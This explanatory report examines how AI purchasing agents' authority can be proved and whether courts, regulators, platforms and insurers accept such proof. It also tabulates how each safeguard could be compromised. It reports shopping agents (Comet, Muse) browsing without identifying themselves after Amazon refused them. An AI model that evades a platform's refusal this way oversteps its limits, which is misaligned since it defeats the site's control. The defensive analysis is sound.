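| Proof | Whom Birch has to trust | What a single compromise yields | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service registration | The registration authority, the log keeper and whoever controls the domain | A registered agent under Alder's domain | Probably, if Alder watches the log |
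| vLEI role credential | GLEIF, the issuer and the register or documents it checked | A false officer of Alder | Probably, if the issuer's log contains the credential or Alder checks its public page |
| Delegation credential | Whoever holds the signing key | New agents with limits of the thief's choice | Usually only when an unexpected order or invoice arrives |
| Approval of one transaction | The holder of the approval key and the maker of the screen | Approval of terms that nobody at Alder saw | When Alder compares the payment with what it meant to buy |
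| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, whoever lists the approved programs and whoever can open the machine | Valid reports about software that isn't running | Hardly ever from the report itself |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The author of the equations, the source of the figures and, in some systems, the people who ran the setup | Valid proofs for orders that break the policy | Not from the proof, but possibly from an audit of the equations or figures |
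| Receipts in an outside log | The enforcement point and the log keeper | False receipts, or actions with no receipt | Deletions show up if people compare saved roots. Missing actions show up only in other records, such as bank statements |

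## Will courts, regulators and platforms accept the proofs?

Suppose Birch has a 9,000-euro order with a valid signature, the delegation credential behind it and a receipt from the enforcement point, all genuine, but Alder refuses to pay. Birch now has to persuade a judge who may not know what a hash chain is. Alder also put effort into producing this evidence, and benefits less from that effort if its bank, its insurer and other websites ignore the evidence.

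### What a signature proves in court

An American court would first ask whether the records are what Birch claims they are. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to believe the claim, and Birch can provide it by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has also allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that an electronic process produced the record accurately, or that a copy matches the original, which experts usually check by comparing hashes. Birch then doesn't have to bring an engineer to court just to introduce the receipt.

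The judge or jury may still decide the software was wrong. American law also doesn't presume that Alder placed the order. Under section 9 of UETA, the US model law on electronic transactions, a signature counts as Alder's if it was Alder's act. Birch has to prove that it was, but can do so in any way, including by showing how well the security procedure works. If Alder says a thief used the key, evidence that the key never left a security chip would help Birch a good deal.

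Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a court can't reject a signature as evidence just because it is electronic. "Qualified" signatures have the strongest legal effects, but they need a certificate from a supervised provider and an approved device to protect the key. Companies can use a qualified seal in the same way.

| Birch's evidence | US federal rules and UETA | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| An order signed with the agent's ordinary key | Admissible, but Birch must prove it was Alder's act | Admissible, and the court decides how much it proves |
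| An order under Alder's qualified seal | No special status | The court presumes that it is unaltered and came from Alder |
| A credential with the head of purchasing's qualified signature | No special status | Same legal effect as a handwritten signature |
| A receipt in an outside log | Needs no live witness if a qualified person certifies it | The court presumes that it is unaltered and in the right order, if the log is a qualified ledger |

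Only a natural person can make a qualified signature, so the agent can't make one, but Alder's policy engine could apply Alder's qualified seal to every order it approves. Few if any of the designs for agents require qualified keys, so most signatures made under them would not get the EU presumptions. Even a sealed order is only presumed to come from Alder, and whether it binds Alder still depends on the law of agency or the supply agreement.

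Amendments to eIDAS from 2024 could make it easier to check whether the head of purchasing may commit the company. A qualified provider can now attest to a person's attributes with the same legal effect as a paper document. Such providers should be able to check attributes, including powers to represent a company, against official sources. But the check helps only if an official source records the head of purchasing's power.

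If someone misuses a key, who bears the loss depends on the setting. In a German court, a valid qualified signature counts as genuine unless Alder presents facts that raise serious doubt about who signed. Merely claiming theft wouldn't be enough, but records of a break-in at the operator might be.

When a thief makes a transfer from an American business's bank account, who bears the loss depends on the security procedure that the bank and customer agreed. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss unless it can prove that the thief didn't get in through its own people or systems. European consumers have more protection, because a record that someone used their card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that they authorised the payment, though European businesses can waive this protection by contract.

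No reported case seems to have been decided on an agent's signed authority. Courts have experience with other machine records, but not all of it is reassuring. Faulty records from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system helped to convict hundreds of people who ran British post offices. An outside log might have exposed any changes the supplier's staff made remotely to branch accounts, but not the software's own errors, because those were in the records from the start.

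### What regulators have accepted

US bank regulators and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, jointly answered questions about digital credentials on 8 September 2026, according to *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of those regulators. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials* describes a credential much like those proposed for agents. The issuer signs it, cryptography ties it to a device, and the holder unlocks it with something like a PIN or a fingerprint.

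A bank may use such a credential to verify a new customer if a government issued it, it hasn't expired, it shows nationality or residence, and it has a photograph or similar safeguard. A mobile driving licence can qualify. The answers don't require banks to accept these credentials, and they create no new duties. A bank may also use a credential from a private issuer, but must then ensure that the issuer authenticates people as carefully as the bank would.

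FinCEN's guidance accepts signed credentials, but for human customers. It doesn't mention agents, and the PIN or fingerprint assumes that a person is there to unlock the credential. Alder's bank could use the guidance to identify the head of purchasing if she opened a personal account, but her driving licence wouldn't show her powers at Alder or the agent's limits.

The standards agency NIST has addressed the subject more directly but doesn't regulate companies. In a February 2026 concept paper, it asked how organisations could apply existing standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect to agents. It had asked about agents' security in a separate inquiry that January. Neither gives Birch a legal defence for relying on a credential, but NIST's guidance often becomes binding later, when government contracts require it.

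The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. People must also be able to oversee these systems and interrupt them, for instance with a stop button. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

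An agent that buys drill bits is probably not high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require hash chains or logs that a trading partner can check, so an ordinary log on the operator's server could comply. A lighter duty may already affect Alder. Since August 2026, makers of AI systems that deal directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A salesperson at Birch should therefore learn that an AI wrote to them, but not necessarily whose AI it was.

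The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, has received a more ambitious proposal. In *Response to Consultation*, Erik P points out that the board's draft practices for AI concern how institutions oversee agents and include no check on an agent's action as it happens. He wants identity, provenance, consent, authorisation and liability checked before an agent acts, with a receipt afterwards. He compares this to a cash machine, which pays out 200 dollars on a Saturday only after each authority has checked its own condition. The banks then settle from the record on Monday.

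His scheme also ties permission to a hash of the agent's model, tools and settings, and any change cancels the permission. This would have blocked the update that accidentally switched off Alder's daily limit. The most useful item for Birch is liability, which Erik P defines as an attestation that binds a responsible party to the action. If Alder signed one for each order, Birch would have a promise to pay and evidence of who made it. But the scheme is a submission from one individual with related patent applications, and the board does not have to adopt it.

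Governments may themselves issue identities to agents. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Estonia plans to assign digital identities to AI agents. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, it also reports that China has announced a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all agents and a seven-part national standard. The article doesn't say what legal effect either identity would have or whether foreign companies could check it. A state identity could settle who answers for an agent, which is difficult for private issuers. It would also make it easier for the state to stop an agent from operating or to see whom the agent deals with.

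### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Birch wants orders, so it will probably accept an agent once it knows that someone will pay. Amazon has more to lose from accepting agents. Its dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

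According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the release of its Comet browser that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the browser's requests, which would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and won a temporary ban in March 2026.

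The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. NDTV's *Amazon Loses US Court Ban On Perplexity's AI Shopping Tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It regarded the assistant as a tool, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). It left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

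EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called this conclusion legally and technically right because users operate the tool. But the ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray explain that it depends on Perplexity's servers never having contacted Amazon's directly, and that it leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. LinkedIn enforced such terms against the data company hiQ. Although hiQ had won an earlier appeal under the same anti-hacking law, a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with 500,000 dollars in damages and a permanent injunction.

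Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a judge had cut some of the amended claims but let those about Perplexity's iPhone and iPad assistant proceed.

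The other dispute is with Meta, whose personal agent, Muse, appeared in September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of its pages. Meta says Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without being able to see them. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* adds that Muse can pay with a single-use card, which limits what a thief could do with the card number.

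Muse may be in a weaker legal position than Comet. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Meta says Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine (a simulated computer). If that machine is on Meta's servers, those servers contact Amazon directly, and the reasoning that protected Perplexity may not apply.

Amazon's terms, as copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, require an agent to put its name in every request, in the form "Agent/[agent name]", and to stay out if Amazon has asked it to. Any program can type another agent's name, so a signature would be better evidence of who sent the agent. But that proof would not have let either company in if Amazon had asked its agent to stay out.

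Amazon has similar rules for companies that sell through it, whose agents must identify themselves, follow its Agent Policy and stop access on request. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* notes that Amazon may restrict agents without specifying a threshold or process. Proof of identity would make it easier for Amazon to refuse an agent, which gives the agent's developer a reason not to provide that proof.

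Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions (Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). A signed delegation would prove that the user sent the agent, which Amazon doesn't really dispute. Amazon says its customers have agreed not to use unauthorised agents. If that term is enforceable, the rule of attenuation works against Perplexity, because customers can't pass on a permission they don't have.

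Money also seems to matter more than identity. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, cites people familiar with the talks who say the two main issues are search results and advertising. Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, and an agent can skip the adverts. Perplexity had made the same point, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value", which Meta could fail to do even with perfect credentials.

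For proof of identity to secure an agent's access to a platform, the law would have to limit the platform's right to refuse, as European law does for banks. Since 2019, banks have had to let a licensed company access a customer's payment account if the customer consents. The company identifies itself with a qualified certificate, and the bank may refuse only for justified reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access. No comparable law gives a shopping agent the right to enter an online store.

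### Insurers and buyers

No insurer seems to have announced that it sets premiums based on delegation credentials, attested records or policy proofs. Erik P suggests that receipts could support insurance claims, and argues that insurers in fields like aviation already require identifiable responsibility and documented controls. This is a reason to expect insurers to want such proofs, but it doesn't show that any do now.

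Since 2018, Munich Re has sold insurance against AI systems performing worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with audits of agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. Such an audit is still a kind of contractual assurance, because a trading partner has to trust the auditor and can't check each action.

Insurers might want more than a customer's word. In a 2022 dispute over ordinary computer security, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel International Control Services' policy after a ransomware attack, because the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy. Evidence that Travelers could check before it sold the policy might have prevented the dispute.

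The insurer also has to know how much the evidence is worth. Suppose it expects Alder's agent to cause losses of 3,000 euros a year, or 2,000 with outside receipts. It could cut the premium by about 1,000 euros if Alder gets the receipts. But if the logging service costs 1,500 euros, Alder won't buy it for the discount alone. Nobody yet has enough data on claims involving purchasing agents, with and without receipts, to say whether 1,000 is the right figure.

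There is also no clear public example of a buyer awarding a contract because a supplier could prove control of its agents. Large customers already ask software suppliers for security audit reports, and they may prefer to add questions about agents to those audits.

When a cardholder confirms an online purchase with their bank, card network rules often shift fraud losses from the merchant to the bank. A similar rule for signed agent mandates would give merchants a direct reason to demand them, and would increase adoption more than another specification would.

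### Who controls the standards

Birch may soon face customers who use TRACE records, AP2 mandates, x401 approvals and Proof-of-Control v0.1 evidence. These cover different things, so Birch may need several of them. It also has to decide which issuers to trust for each, though a small supplier will probably leave that choice to its software company.

The companies that write these specifications often sell products based on them. Proof wrote x401 and provides the first live implementation. Biometric Update reports that Proof intends to submit the protocol to the FIDO Alliance's working group. Standards often begin this way, and companies that build products often know the practical problems best. The danger is that a specification might require something its author already has and others would have to buy. Review by competitors offers some protection. An independent second implementation would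 offer more, because it would show that another company can build the product from the text alone.

An open licence gives less protection than it seems to, because somebody still decides whose signatures count. The Legal Context Protocol, for example, has an open licence that lets anyone copy its text. Its sponsors plan to hand it to a neutral foundation, but somebody would still have to make that decision after the transfer.

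It is also unclear who will check the verifiers. In the EU, providers of qualified certificates must pass an audit at least every two years, and national authorities publish lists of approved providers. There seems to be no comparable scheme for software that checks agents' mandates or attestation reports. Without one, faults in a verifier can easily go unnoticed. In 2015 the security researcher Tim McLean reported that several libraries for checking JSON Web Tokens, the format OpenID Connect uses for ID tokens, accepted forged tokens marked as unsigned. The libraries also accepted genuine tokens, so their users would have noticed nothing wrong in normal operation.

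A shared set of deliberately bad credentials would catch many such faults. It could include an expired grant, an order one euro over the limit, a reused nonce and a chain that gives a sub-agent more authority than its parent. Birch's software company could publish the results, and Birch could see that a product had failed without understanding the cryptography.

A few companies may come to decide which agents can act. Browser makers already have similar power over websites. In 2024, after a series of compliance failures by Entrust, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from the company, and Entrust's customers had to find another supplier. That power was useful because it punished poor practice without a court case. But a company that both runs an agent and decides which agents are trustworthy could use it against competitors.

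Digital Watch notes that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and that some critics fear disclosure rules will protect it from competition. Amazon replies that delivery apps also have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to Digital Trends, it also says that its own tool for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon's position is consistent, but a small brand loses much less by opting out than a new shopping agent loses by being excluded from Amazon.

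Allowing several issuers would reduce this power. If one issuer refused to certify Alder's agent for a bad reason, Alder could go to another. But an impostor could go to whichever issuer checks least. FinCEN's rule that a bank is responsible for its private issuers deals with that risk, but encourages banks to accept only a few large issuers whose checks they know. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help more than simply adding issuers, because ten issuers that all follow one platform's secret list offer no real choice.

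### Privacy and the name behind the agent

Evidence about agents can also reveal a lot about people. An agent that shows its owner's name to every website it visits leaves a record of everything the owner considered buying. *Comment to FinCEN on AML/CFT Programs*, by Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, argues that collecting and keeping sensitive identity data creates risks of its own, and that regulators should encourage proofs of single attributes instead. The comment concerns bank customers, but the argument is at least as strong for agents, which may contact hundreds of sites in a day.

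The usual reply is selective disclosure. An issuer computes a separate hash for each fact in a credential,

*h*ᵢ = Hash(*random number*ᵢ, *name of fact*ᵢ, *value*ᵢ),

and signs the list of hashes. To show that she is over 18, the owner reveals that fact and its random number. The website recomputes the hash, finds it in the signed list and learns none of the other facts. The random numbers stop it from guessing them.

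But the signature and the list are the same each time, so two shops that compare notes can tell they dealt with the same person. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of credentials with different random numbers and keys, and the agent uses each credential only once. Some newer signature schemes instead let the holder produce a new proof each time from a single credential. Neither method hides the link if other data reveals it, as a delivery address usually does.

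Birch needs a name when it ships on credit, but a site that only shows prices doesn't. For cases in between, Chan and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could hold the name in escrow. But this makes the intermediary's records attractive to thieves and convenient for governments to target.

If two organisations each held part of the key to those records, a thief would have to steal both parts, but legitimate requests would also take longer. If Birch's claim is for 9,000 euros, Birch can probably wait a few weeks for a name, but a company whose systems an agent is attacking needs one sooner. The rules would therefore need a faster procedure for emergencies, and whoever runs it would have to judge which emergencies are real.
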